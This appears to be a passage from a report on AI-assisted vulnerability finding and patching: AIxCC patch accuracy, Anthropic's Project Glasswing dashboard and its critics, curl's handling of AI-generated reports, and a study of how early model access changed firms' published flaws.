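Many patches that passed every automatic check turned out to be wrong when an expert read them. The two simple agents had error rates of 38% and 46% among the patches that passed. The better finalists had lower rates, about 16% for Team Atlanta and 21% for Trail of Bits. Another finalist, Shellphish, had no wrong patches, but it filtered its patches strictly and earned about a third as many points for them as Team Atlanta did.

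The agent often treated only the symptom. It would stop an infinite loop by limiting the number of repetitions, leaving the faulty logic in place. Other patches closed one path to the flaw but left another open. One patch stopped an image library from crashing but gave pictures the wrong colours at their edges, which no test checked. Another removed a crash by deleting the line that released some memory, so the program leaked memory instead.

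Every finalist and both simple agents failed to patch the same seven Java flaws. Four of these were infinite loops. A crash normally produces a report that points toward the faulty line, but a program that hangs provides much less information, and the patching agents depended heavily on those reports.

Later work found the same weakness. In *From AIxCC to OpenSSF*, Jeff Diecks of the Linux Foundation reports that researchers reviewed 630 AI-generated patches by hand and found that 20% to 40% were wrong, though all the wrong ones had passed automatic validation. Choosing among patches from several systems did at least as well as using the best single system, but a reviewer was still needed. A maintainer who installs a bad patch may be worse off than before, because people then believe the flaw is fixed.

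### From planted flaws to real ones

Planted flaws let organisers measure the share that a system misses and compare teams on identical work. They cannot show how many flaws remain in real software, or whether those flaws resemble the planted ones. Each scored project came with ready-made instructions for building and testing it. The organisers did not score five challenges that lacked the test programs that feed inputs to the code. Old or unusual software may also lack these programs, but its owners still have to secure it.

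Counts differ of the real flaws that turned up by accident. DARPA first announced 18, six in C and 12 in Java, with 11 patches, all for Java. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25, of which the systems had patched 12. Woeste's *Hack to the Future* gives 27, the number that Ada Logics, a security firm, reproduced before anyone reported them to maintainers.

Not all of the 27 mattered. The maintainers of Apache POI, a library for reading office documents, warn users to expect any kind of error when processing a file, so they did not regard such errors as security flaws. Projects had already fixed some of the others, perhaps because the contest had given them its test programs early and they had found the problems themselves. Woeste suggests that future systems should read a project's documentation before deciding what to report. A reproducible crash in the right place earned points in the contest,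 but a maintainer also has to ask whether an attacker could gain anything from it.

The systems patched 80% of the planted flaws they found but, by Zhang and colleagues' count, only 48% of the real ones. In the simple model of attackers and defenders described earlier, better tools always help attackers if defenders fix half or less of what they find. That threshold can't be applied strictly here because there were few real flaws, many of them were harmless, and maintainers can write patches themselves. Still, the lower rate for real flaws is a reason not to treat the contest's 80% rate as a forecast.

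After the final, DARPA offered the seven teams another $1.4 million to use their systems on important software, up to $10,000 per project. By March 2026 the teams had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Android, Linux, SQLite and the data store Redis, and DARPA had paid $830,000, according to the trade publication Cybersecurity Dive.

Maintainers seem to have accepted most of what the teams sent them. FuzzingBrain, the project that grew out of the fourth-placed system, lists 62 flaws found in 26 projects since the contest. Maintainers have confirmed 43 and patched 36. Woeste, of the Open Source Technology Improvement Fund, reports that Team Atlanta found 25 flaws in 16 projects, of which maintainers had fixed nine and confirmed eight more. In both cases, maintainers confirmed or fixed a little over two-thirds of the flaws, and some of the rest may still be waiting for an answer.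 The fund and OpenSSF offer to check reports and patches before they reach maintainers.

All seven teams published their code, as the rules required, but *OSS-CRS* (Chin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that the systems were still largely unusable by outsiders more than six months later. Team Atlanta's winning system needed more than 20 virtual machines in a cloud environment that the organisers had since shut down. Chin and colleagues built a common platform that runs on an ordinary local machine, moved Team Atlanta's system onto it, and found 10 new flaws, three of them serious, in eight projects.

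The companies that run critical infrastructure have been slower still. Tyler Nighswander, a researcher at Theori, told Cybersecurity Dive that the company had signed agreements with "fewer than five" of them. Some did not understand how the tools would work on their equipment, some thought their own staff were enough, and some wanted help but could not get permission. The best progress so far is in medical devices, where Trail of Bits works with the US Department of Health and Human Services and has helped fix many flaws. It had to build an entirely new system because the devices' software usually comes as machine code, which is harder for language models to analyze than the source code provided in the contest.

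## Project Glasswing and open-source software

On 7 April 2026, eight months after DARPA's final, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but decided not to release it to the public. It also launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations early access to the model so they could find and fix flaws in important software. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* (2026), from the policy institute IAPS, describes the project as a differential access program for a few major technology companies. By late May, the project had about 50 partners.

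While the partners searched their own products, Anthropic searched open-source code. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, reports that the company had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects with Mythos Preview. One flaw it found was in wolfSSL, an encryption library that runs on billions of devices. The flaw would have let an attacker forge the certificates that websites use to prove their identity, so that a fake bank site would look genuine. The library's maintainers have since patched the flaw.

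Anthropic cannot tell what share of the flaws its models missed because, unlike DARPA, it did not plant them. Outsiders can only track how many findings reach a maintainer and how many of those lead to a patch.

### What the dashboard counts

Anthropic (2026) publishes a dashboard that tracks its findings from first detection to the maintainer's fix. The 2 November 2026 version starts with 37,966 candidates. The glossary in Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any distinct crash or suspected flaw that Claude has produced, before anyone has checked it. The total covers a year of work by several Claude models, including Mythos Preview.

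Six outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of the candidates, or about one in six. A firm reproduces and triages each candidate, then writes a report for the maintainer if the bug is real. The firms confirmed 6,009 of the candidates they reviewed, or 94.2%, which Anthropic calls the true positive rate.

Anthropic had sent maintainers 1,862 of the confirmed findings. It may have had no reason to send some of the other 4,147, because the confirmed total includes bugs that somebody had already reported and bugs that the maintainer is unlikely to fix. But the company says that many real bugs have not yet been reported because it and the firms lack the capacity.

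Another 3,225 findings went straight to maintainers without the outside review, in some cases at the maintainers' request. According to the dashboard, these may include false positives. Together the two routes account for 5,087 reports to 680 projects. Nearly two-thirds of those reports skipped the outside review, although human confirmation is the general rule under Anthropic's disclosure policy.

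Maintainers had responded to 3,635 reports and patched 629 of the reported flaws. Anthropic counts a patch once the maintainer releases it, even if the maintainer never replied to the report. This figure does not measure how many users have installed the patches. The dashboard also lists 733 identifiers, of which 230 are CVEs and 503 are advisories on the code-hosting site GitHub. There are more identifiers than patches because one flaw can have both kinds, and a flaw can get an identifier before anyone has fixed it.

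*Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a post to a security mailing list, reproduces the main figures for 22 May, which makes a comparison possible.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Findings reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Of these, sent without outside review | 1,129 | 3,225 |
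| Patched | 97 (6% of reports) | 629 (12% of reports) |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Patches increased faster than reports, so a larger share of reported findings now has a known patch, but the number of findings without one still tripled.

In May, Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches. Most maintainers were still early in the 90 days the company allowed them, some had probably fixed flaws without announcing it, and the model was adding work to an already overloaded system. Several maintainers had told the company they were short of time, and some had asked it to send reports more slowly. The company put the average time to patch a serious flaw at two weeks, but that average can include only patched flaws, so it leaves out the slowest cases.

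By November the first reason no longer applied to the early reports. Even if all 629 patches were for findings reported by 22 May, 967 of those 1,596 findings would still have had no known patch more than five months later. Some of the 967 were probably duplicates or bugs that the maintainers judged harmless.

The delay matters because the head start was temporary. AISI estimates that open-weight models may have caught up with the April version of Mythos Preview by November. Anyone with such a model can search the same public code. Some of the flaws they find will be ones that Anthropic's reviewers confirmed months earlier but nobody has reported to the maintainer.

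### Why the counts of fixes differ

The most detailed criticism of these figures comes from Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), published on 9 November, reports 217 fixes, about a third of Anthropic's 629.

Garrity took the lower figure from the ledger, a list of 7,349 findings that Anthropic publishes with the dashboard. While a flaw is secret, its entry contains little more than a hash, a code calculated from the text of the finding. Once Anthropic publishes the text, anyone can recalculate the code and check that the company has not changed the finding. Anthropic adds the project's name and the type of flaw only when the disclosure period ends. A flaw that a maintainer patched last week can therefore count toward the 629 before the ledger shows it as fixed.

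This delay probably explains only part of the difference. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found a similar mismatch in early September, when the dashboard showed 421 patches and the ledger 202. Under Anthropic's May policy of publishing details around 45 days after a patch, most of those 421 fixes should have been public by 2 November, but the ledger had only 217. Garrity also found that Anthropic's separate lists of CVEs and GitHub advisories did not match the main ledger, and suspects that the company did not review the ledger enough before publishing it.

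VulnCheck also overstates its case when it says that Anthropic fixed just 15 more flaws between September and November. That is only the change in the ledger, and the dashboard's count of patches rose by 208 over the same period. Anthropic also does not write most of the patches, so their number reflects the maintainers' capacity at least as much as the company's effort.

### Duplicates, severity and the true positive rate

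The number of ledger entries marked as duplicates rose from two in September to 1,670 in November, according to VulnCheck's table (its summary gives 1,654). Under Anthropic's definition, a duplicate describes the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings, and bugs that somebody else had already reported go under other labels. The rise therefore mostly reflects how often Claude found the same bug more than once, and when Anthropic noticed. Garrity instead presents it as proof of an earlier warning that the longer Anthropic kept findings to itself, the more likely other people were to find and fix the same flaws.

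That still makes work for maintainers. Anthropic lowered three of its totals in November, including the number of reports, after discovering that many findings it had sent were duplicates. Some maintainers probably had to check the same bug twice.

Repeated searches that keep finding the same bugs could also be mildly good news for defenders, since the model may have few left to find. However, DARPA's finalists discovered that a single mistake can make a program crash in hundreds of ways, so the duplicates may only show that Claude is bad at recognising one bug in different forms. Maintainers had patched 18 of the published flaws before Anthropic reported them, which is better evidence for Garrity's warning. That number was small in September, but it could grow as the unreported findings get older.

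VulnCheck also asks how the true positive rate could rise from 90.8% in May to 94.2% while duplicates and withdrawals increased. Duplicates do not lower the rate. Anthropic counts a finding as a true positive if an outside firm judges it to be real, even if somebody had already reported it or the maintainer will never fix it because no attacker can reach the code. The rate also does not cover the 3,225 findings that skipped the review, and it may not hold for the remaining candidates, because Anthropic prioritizes findings that seem serious. Anthropic calls the number of patches a more reliable but slower measure of impact.

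Claude also tends to rate flaws as more serious than people do. By 22 May, reviewers had examined 1,752 findings that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical, the two most serious levels. They confirmed 1,587 as real but rated only 1,094, or 62% of the total, high or critical. Among ledger entries rated by both Claude and maintainers, Garrity found that Claude had rated 91.5% high or critical and maintainers 51.3%. Inflated ratings waste time even when every bug is real, because a maintainer with many unread reports needs to know which to open first.

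VulnCheck's last measure is how many of the vulnerabilities attackers have exploited. It attributes 442 CVEs to Anthropic, based on the ledger, public credits and changes to the Linux kernel. That is about 0.5% of the 93,450 CVEs published in 2026 up to that point. VulnCheck knows of attacks that exploited two of the 442, including a critical flaw in the publishing platform Ghost. Garrity takes this as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger.

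The low number has other possible explanations. A successful project would also lead to few attacks, because maintainers would fix the flaws before attackers could use them. Attackers may not have needed new flaws, since the NCSC found in November that they were still succeeding with old ones. Most of Anthropic's findings also have no CVE yet, so this count would miss attacks on those flaws.

### Is the model better than others?

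In June, Bruce Schneier (2026) called Project Glasswing a "fantastic PR move" in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* and complained that Anthropic was asking for trust while withholding the details. He found it strange that maintainers had patched almost none of the flaws, and said it was "just not true" that Mythos found vulnerabilities better than other models did.

The complaint about secrecy was fair, and the ledger has only partly resolved it. The low number of patches is easier to understand now that maintainers have explained publicly how little time they have. Schneier's short post includes no test to support the comparison with other models.

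*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, collected the public evidence. Skeptics had pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well as Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests. According to a summary on the website jc-aiwiki, Epoch concluded that Mythos Preview was much better at developing exploits, about seven months ahead of the trend and well ahead of GPT-5.5, but that the improvement in discovering flaws in real software was much less clear. The number of CVEs rose sharply after Glasswing began, but so did spending on the search for flaws. An older model with the same budget might also have found thousands.

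This distinction explains some of the disagreement. AISI's simulated attacks, in which Mythos Preview did better than any earlier model, mostly measure exploitation, while Glasswing's counts measure discovery. Those counts depend on the model's skill, the money Anthropic spent and the amount of code it chose to scan. A fair comparison would give two models the same code and budget, and have reviewers judge the findings without knowing which model produced them.

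### What happened at curl

The file-transfer tool curl, one of the projects in DARPA's final, is built into phones, cars, televisions and game consoles and has perhaps 30 billion installations. Daniel Stenberg, who founded curl almost 30 years ago and works on it full-time, has written about each stage of the project's dealings with Anthropic.

In *curl up 2026 summary*, Stenberg (2026) describes accepting an offer of access to Mythos Preview through the Linux Foundation. The access never arrived, so someone who already had access scanned curl's code and sent Stenberg the report on 6 May. It listed five "confirmed security vulnerabilities". After several hours of review, curl's security team agreed that one was a vulnerability and rated it low, the least serious level. Of the other four, three described limits that curl's documentation already explained, and one was an ordinary bug.

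Stenberg concluded that the excitement about the model had been "primarily marketing". Other AI tools had already led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months, many more than this scan. But Stenberg pointed out that the earlier tools had more and easier bugs to find, so the comparison favored them. The report described about 20 further bugs well, with hardly any false alarms. Stenberg considers all modern AI tools much better at finding flaws than traditional tools, and warns that projects that do not use them leave flaws for attackers to find.

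By autumn, the single scan in May looked like a poor guide to what Anthropic's models could find. On 15 September, Luna Tong of Anthropic used the company's new scanning service to find and report a flaw in curl. *A UAF turned RCE* (Stenberg, 2026) calls it one of curl's worst in a long time. The curl team confirmed the flaw within hours and rated its severity high, the first such rating since October 2023. They also brought the next release forward by two weeks, to 14 October. Stenberg thought a successful attack very unlikely because so many conditions would have to be right.

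The security firm Aisle has found more flaws in curl than Anthropic has. Its AI tools led to 35 published curl CVEs in about a year, more than any other group or person has found, according to *A curl audit by Aisle* (Stenberg, 2026). Stenberg praises the accuracy of the findings and the skilled people behind them. Aisle's staff have also written several dozen changes to curl's code, which saves the maintainers work that a report alone would create.

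### A project with too many good reports

For years, Stenberg had complained that people sent curl AI-generated reports of flaws that did not exist. By Stenberg's account, such reports had practically disappeared since spring 2026. The new problem was the large number of accurate reports. Hundreds had arrived in recent months, and all of them involved AI.

In May curl was getting more than one report a day, twice the rate of 2025 and four to five times that of 2024. For each real flaw, someone has to triage the report, patch the code, work out which past versions are affected, draft a public explanation and discuss it all with the person who found the flaw. Stenberg, who was already working 50 hours a week before the increase, was now spending almost every working day on these tasks, and wrote that the pressure had led to worries at home for the first time.

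Curl's maintainers refused vulnerability reports throughout July. They felt relieved within days and returned to reviewing new features and improving the documentation. Stenberg said the break was possibly the project's best decision in a long while. Several other open-source projects also took breaks. At the end of the month, nobody could be sure whether attackers had benefited, though Stenberg doubted it.

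The reports resumed, and in October about ten arrived each day, according to *Daniel's week* (Stenberg, 2026). Since 26 October, curl has asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws on its public GitHub page. Only high and critical flaws stay private. *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (Stenberg, 2026) notes that over the last few years, more than 90% of reports quickly turned out to be below high severity.

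This abandons coordinated disclosure for most of curl's flaws. Attackers can now read about a minor flaw before a fixed version exists, and Stenberg accepts that they will have slightly longer to exploit it. In return, anyone can help judge the report, write the patch or check it. Many researchers already use AI to look for gaps in curl's fixes, or for similar mistakes elsewhere, as soon as the fixes are announced. If the work is public from the start, they can find those problems before the release instead of after it.

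The curl team considered rejecting all low-severity reports, but under CVE rules someone else could then assign the CVE. Instead, the team has become stricter about what counts as a vulnerability. Many of the AI-assisted reports describe sequences of commands so odd that no real program is likely to use them, and the team increasingly treats these as ordinary bugs.

The new policy depends on people judging severity correctly, since a serious flaw reported in public by mistake would be visible to everyone. Stenberg considers this a small risk because reporters almost never understate what they have found. Attackers could also combine several publicly reported minor flaws into something more dangerous than any one of them. The policy makes more sense if attackers with similar AI tools can find the minor flaws anyway, because secrecy then protects users less than it used to.

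### Anthropic's opt-in scanner

Anthropic responded to its backlog mainly by offering maintainers findings without human review, which had become the bottleneck. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), published on 8 October, introduced OSS Scanner, a free service that periodically searches participating projects for vulnerabilities using the company's strongest models. Gooding (2026), in *Anthropic Gives Open Source Maintainers a Fast Track to Mythos Vulnerability Findings*, explains that the reports include proposed fixes.

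VulnCheck objects that this moves the work of checking from Anthropic to the maintainers. It does, but only projects that ask for the service receive the reports. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* page says the service is for established, important projects that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. This makes it a poor fit for small projects with one overworked volunteer, which may need the most help.

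Curl joined in late October, when its maintainers were struggling to keep up. On 5 November it received a single email listing 45 vulnerabilities and 23 ordinary bugs. Anthropic rated one of the vulnerabilities medium and the other 44 low. Stenberg entered the 45 reports into curl's public list over several days to spare the team, and gave the results on 18 November in *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026).

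| Curl's verdict on the 45 reports | Number |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The last report had the problem backwards, and its proposed change would have introduced the flaw it warned about. VulnCheck made its earlier count, in which curl had rejected 19 of 34 reports and confirmed six, before the team had finished.

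These results help explain how Anthropic can report a true positive rate of 94% while maintainers complain about false claims. Of the 45 reports, 41 (91%) described a real problem in the code, close to the rate that the outside firms found elsewhere. But only five (11%) described something that curl considers a vulnerability. Stenberg judged the reports to be high quality but "way too eager" to call bugs vulnerabilities. Curl had also recently raised its own threshold, so part of the difference comes from the project rather than the model.

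Anthropic's scanner gave curl one of its most important reports in years and, two months later, a large batch of mostly trivial ones. The one serious flaw may have justified the effort of reading the rest, even though the average report was nearly useless. Maintainers have to decide whether they have time for that work. Stenberg wrote that curl might reconsider taking part if the findings remained so minor.

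### Money and patches

Anthropic has also offered money and tools. In May it announced a partnership with Alpha-Omega, an open-source security project that helps maintainers process and triage reports. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced a $35 million fund for securing open-source software. The fund consists of credits, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026).

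Credits of this kind help a project scan its code or draft patches with AI, but they do not pay a maintainer to read the results. Stenberg has asked companies that build curl into their products to buy support contracts, so that the project can hire more developers. Paying customers kept their support during the July break, which gave other companies a reason to sign up, but none did. Stenberg took this to mean that commercial users were not worried, though they may simply have expected the volunteers to come back.

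AI could reduce the maintainers' work if it wrote patches they could trust. In the first three weeks of Claude Security, Anthropic's scanning tool for businesses, customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in their own code. Anthropic knew of 97 patches in open-source projects at the time. It attributes the difference largely to companies being able to change their own code, while open-source fixes usually have to wait for a volunteer and for the disclosure process. The comparison is rough, because the companies' flaws may have been easier to fix and the figure does not show how many of their patches were correct.

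At curl, some of the patches that came with the 45 reports were almost exactly what the project needed. More often, a person had to work through a long report and write the fix. This fits the high error rates that researchers following up DARPA's contest found in AI-written patches. By 18 November, 11 of the bugs were still unfixed.

More AI-written patches can also mean more work for maintainers. In October Stenberg described a steep rise in proposed changes to curl made with AI. He said some were of poor quality and came with long explanations that the senders did not seem to understand. Curl now limits each contributor to two open proposals at a time, whether or not they use AI.

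Maintainers can also reduce the attack surface of their software by removing or restricting code that outsiders can reach, so that any flaws in it matter less. *Claude flagged 493 issues reducing the attack surface of OSS code* (Constantin, 2026) reports on an Anthropic effort to do this in 25 open-source projects. The security researcher Halvar Flake called the approach "the one thing that reliably works". It could protect users from flaws that nobody has found yet, but a maintainer still has to check whether anyone depends on a feature before removing it.

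## What early access did for large software firms

Unlike curl, most organisations that received Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 can assign large teams of paid engineers to their own products. Mosk (2026) measured the model's effect on these organisations in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* The study compares the change in the number of flaws they published after getting access with the change at firms that could not get the model.

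### Firms with the model and firms without it

The group with access has 13 members. Twelve are the launch partners of Project Glasswing, including Microsoft, Google, Apple and Cisco. The other is IBM, which joined in May. Mosk calls them all firms, although one is the non-profit Linux Foundation and another is Anthropic itself.

The main comparison group is 267 Chinese firms, including Huawei, Lenovo and the router makers Tenda and TOTOLINK. Anthropic has barred Chinese-controlled companies from all its models since September 2025, so none of them could join the project later. Mosk also uses a second comparison group of 26 large non-Chinese firms, such as Oracle, Intel and Adobe, but only up to the end of May, because on 2 June Anthropic extended the project to about 150 more organisations. It did not name them, and they may include many large Western companies. Anthropic also bars Russian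 firms, but the nine in the sample published only ten flaws in a year, so adding them makes no difference.

Mosk counted the flaws in each firm's products that became public each month from October 2025 to September 2026, six months on either side of the launch. Nearly all of these flaws have a CVE. Mosk then tested whether the counts rose by a larger proportion at firms with access than at firms without it. This comparison removes any general rise, such as one from better public AI models, as long as that rise would have affected both groups in the same proportion.

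The Chinese firms had AI models of their own, so the study compares Mythos Preview with weaker models, not with no AI at all. One measure of the difference is ExploitBench, a test from Carnegie Mellon University that uses 41 real flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model gets a faulty copy of V8 and the patch for the flaw, and has to build the most powerful exploit it can. Its score is the percentage of 16 possible steps toward full control that it reaches, averaged over the flaws. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, gives these scores:

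| Model | Developer | ExploitBench score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic (US) | 57.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI (US) | 40.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic (US) | 38.1 |
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai (China) | 21.4 |

ExploitBench gives the model a known flaw and tests how well it can exploit it, but the Glasswing firms mainly needed to find flaws. Epoch AI pointed out in June that every public test of finding flaws in source code had become too easy to distinguish the best models from one another. On CAISI's other main cyber test, a set of hacking puzzles, GPT-5.5 scored 70.5 and Mythos Preview scored 65.6. Mythos Preview may therefore have had a smaller lead in finding flaws than the ExploitBench scores suggest.

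Chinese models also improved during the study. In a joint British and American test, Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released in July, scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, according to UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August, and that it ranked behind only Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Z.ai's own ExploitBench comparison. Z.ai gave the model to selected security partners first and delayed the public release for two weeks, so Chinese defenders had it for only the last few weeks of Mosk's period.

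### More flaws, and more serious ones

Mosk's main result is a coefficient of 0.784. The analysis takes the natural logarithm of each firm's monthly flaw count, after adding one because many firms had months with no flaws and zero has no logarithm. A difference between logarithms corresponds to a ratio, so the coefficient represents a ratio of e^0.784, or about 2.19. The firms with access thus published about 2.2 times as many flaws as they would have if their counts had grown at the same rate as the Chinese firms' counts, an increase of about 120%.

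Before the launch, the average firm in the group published 29 flaws a month. Adding one, multiplying by 2.19 and subtracting one gives about 65, or 36 more each month. The estimate is imprecise because there are only 13 firms. A method suited to small groups gives a 95% range of 0.34 to 1.23 on the log scale, or about 1.4 to 3.4 times as many flaws.

The firms' actual average quadrupled, to 116 published flaws a month. The estimate is lower partly because it weights every firm equally, and a few very large firms had the biggest increases. From June to September, Microsoft published 592 flaws a month, up from 100 before the launch, and Google published 671, up from 70. When Mosk used a method that gives large firms more weight, the estimated factor rose to 3.1.

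The number of high-impact flaws, those with an above-average potential for damage, rose by a factor of 2.5. Published memory-handling mistakes, which are among the easiest for AI to find because a crash can confirm them automatically, roughly doubled. So did flaws that are harder to find because they require understanding how a program is supposed to behave, such as a missing permission check. At curl, by contrast, most of what Anthropic's scanner reported in November was trivial. The firms had presumably discarded their own trivial findings before publishing, and the number they discarded is not in the public record.

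The median delay between reserving a CVE number and publishing the flaw fell from 75 days to 22. This suggests that the firms were not releasing old findings they had kept back, because releasing those should have made the delay longer.

The main result is harder to attribute to early access when the flaws are split by who was credited with finding them. The firms' own teams found about 4 published flaws per firm each month before access and 32 afterwards. But reports from outsiders also tripled, from 18 to 54 a month, and accounted for more of the total increase than the firms' own finds. Independent researchers did not have Mythos Preview, so the firms' access cannot directly explain their reports. Some of these outsiders may have worked for other Glasswing partners, and others probably used public models or followed the publicity. Mosk's comparison would have removed this effect if outsiders'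 reports on Chinese products had risen as fast, but they did not. The eightfold rise in the firms' own finds is therefore better evidence for the value of early access than the doubling of the total.

### Did fixing slow down?

Mosk used reports that do not depend on the firms' own searches. The Zero Day Initiative, a programme that passes researchers' reports of flaws to software makers, records when it reported each flaw and publishes the details once the maker has released a patch. In 658 cases, the firms with access became no slower at patching than other makers, and the estimate rules out a slowdown of more than about 13%. The security teams of Linux distributions, which package open-source software for users, also released fixes as quickly as before, typically within a day of a flaw's publication.

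Patching that was "no slower" could still be slow, because before the launch the firms with access had patched only 28% of the initiative's reports within 90 days. The figures also leave out every flaw that a firm had not yet fixed and published, so they would not show a growing backlog. By late May, the project's partners had told Anthropic of more than 10,000 serious flaws, most of them still secret. Mosk's estimate implies that the 13 firms together published about 470 extra flaws a month, of all severities. Even well-staffed companies may have been finding flaws much faster than they could fix them.

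### What attackers did with the extra disclosures

Attackers also read disclosures, so doubling them could have led to many more attacks. Mosk checked two public catalogues of flaws that attackers have used. Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of the firms' flaws no later than a month after publication. After the launch, that share fell by 0.9 percentage points, or about two-thirds, relative to the Chinese firms. Most of the drop came from zero-days, the flaws already under attack on the day of publication. Their share fell by about 0.8 points from 1.2%.

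The number of exploited flaws did not change, judging by the comparison with the large non-Chinese firms. Attackers exploited about 6.5 of the firms' newly published flaws a month within three months of publication, both before and after the launch. If 13 firms each publish 29 flaws a month, or about 380 in total, attackers exploit 1.7% of them. If the firms publish 760 and attackers still exploit 6.5, the share halves to 0.9%.

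The share of flaws that are zero-days falls almost automatically when firms scan their own code. Firms often learn of a zero-day because somebody detects an attack, whereas nobody has usually been seen using the flaws that scanning finds. Adding hundreds of those flaws to the total lowers the share even if it prevents no attacks.

The unchanged number is still encouraging. Researchers published exploit code for the new flaws about as often as for earlier ones, and a widely used scoring system rated them about as likely to be attacked. Yet Mosk found no sign that attackers used them, perhaps because attackers have limited time and already had enough flaws to work with.

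There is no evidence so far that the firms removed flaws that attackers were already using. The number of zero-days stayed at about four a month. This is what we would expect if, as Rescorla argued long ago, attackers and defenders mostly find different flaws, but it is too early to tell. Before April, attackers had probably already developed most of the exploits they used in these months, and a change in such a small number is hard to detect. Mosk can rule out a doubling of attacks but not a moderate change in either direction, and describes the fall in the share as "suggestive rather than established".

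The comparison with Chinese firms is weaker here than elsewhere because attacks on their products take longer to detect. The first evidence that attackers have exploited a flaw in a Chinese product typically appears 175 days after the flaw is published, compared with the same day for the Glasswing firms. Only eight Chinese flaws in the study's main period had known attacks within three months, compared with 59 at the Glasswing firms. The comparison with the large non-Chinese firms avoids this problem but covers only flaws published up to May, so it largely misses the rise in AI-assisted attacks that the NCSC observed from September.

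### Researchers who moved elsewhere

Large software makers pay outside researchers for valid reports of security flaws, and those researchers were now competing with Mythos Preview. Mosk followed 7,237 people and teams who had found at least one flaw in 2024. After the launch, those who had worked only on Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws in that code, relative to researchers who had not worked on it. They reported about two and a half times as many in the products of other non-Chinese firms, and were as likely as before to be active in any given month.

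If early access drove away researchers who had concentrated on the Glasswing firms, firms without the model gained some extra scrutiny. But the effect was small, with a typical researcher in this group reporting about one fewer flaw at the Glasswing firms every two years. Part of the decline may have begun before the launch, because these researchers were already finding gradually fewer flaws in Glasswing code during 2025. Newcomers more than replaced them, which is why outside reports to the Glasswing firms tripled overall.

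### How well the comparison holds up

Anthropic chose its partners because much of the world depends on their software, and these companies differ from the Chinese firms in almost every way. Five of the Chinese firms account for about two-thirds of that group's flaws, and the two with the most flaws make routers. Mosk's method adjusts for permanent differences in size, but not for changes in 2026 that affected Microsoft and not Tenda.

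Mosk ran several checks for such changes. The table converts the main coefficients into factors in the same way as before.

| Version of the comparison | Coefficient | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese firms, all flaws | 0.784 | 2.2 |
| Allowing for an existing upward trend at the Glasswing firms | 0.687 | 2.0 |
| Allowing for a separate change from February 2026 | 0.486 | 1.6 |
| Large non-Chinese firms, up to May 2026 | 0.339 | 1.4 |
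| Imaginary launch one year earlier | −0.034 | 1.0 |

The imaginary launch showed no effect, as expected if the two groups had been growing at similar rates. Leaving out any one of the 13 firms made little difference to the results.

The February check is more troubling, because Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 that month and the Chinese firms could not use that model either. When Mosk allows for a change in February, the effect of Mythos Preview falls to a factor of 1.6, and the February change is almost as large. Access to good American models in general may therefore explain much of the increase. But the launch partners were already using Mythos Preview in March, so the February change probably includes some of its effect, and 1.6 is likely too low.

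The comparison with large non-Chinese firms gives only 1.4. It ends two months after the launch, before the largest increases, and some of the 26 firms in it already had the model. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, was testing Mythos Preview by mid-May. Oracle, another of the 26, went from 28 flaws a month before the launch to 719 from June to September, a steeper rise than any of the 13 partners had. Oracle may have received the model in June, or it may have used other tools.

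National rules could also distort the results. China requires software makers to report flaws to a ministry within two days and limits what researchers may share abroad. If officials had tightened these rules in April, Chinese disclosures would have fallen and the Glasswing firms would have looked better by comparison. But Mosk found that Chinese makers published 62 flaws a month under their own CVE numbers after the launch, up from 46, and that the share published through independent bodies hardly changed. Public data cannot reveal flaws that the authorities kept entirely secret.

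Spending may also explain part of the rise, since Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credits for using the model. Epoch AI (2026) notes the same problem with its own count, in which 21 large organisations published about 2,500 serious CVEs in July, five times the monthly record before Mythos Preview. Mosk's study can show the combined effect of the model, money and attention, but not the separate effect of each.

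### What Mozilla and Cloudflare found

A count of published flaws is also a poor guide to how many remain, and it can leave out most of the flaws a company has fixed. According to Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*, Firefox 150 fixed 271 flaws found with an early version of Mythos Preview, compared with 22 found with Opus 4.6 and fixed in Firefox 148. Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. It groups flaws found by its own staff under shared CVE numbers, so three CVEs covered 316 flaws in Firefox 150, including some that the model had not found.

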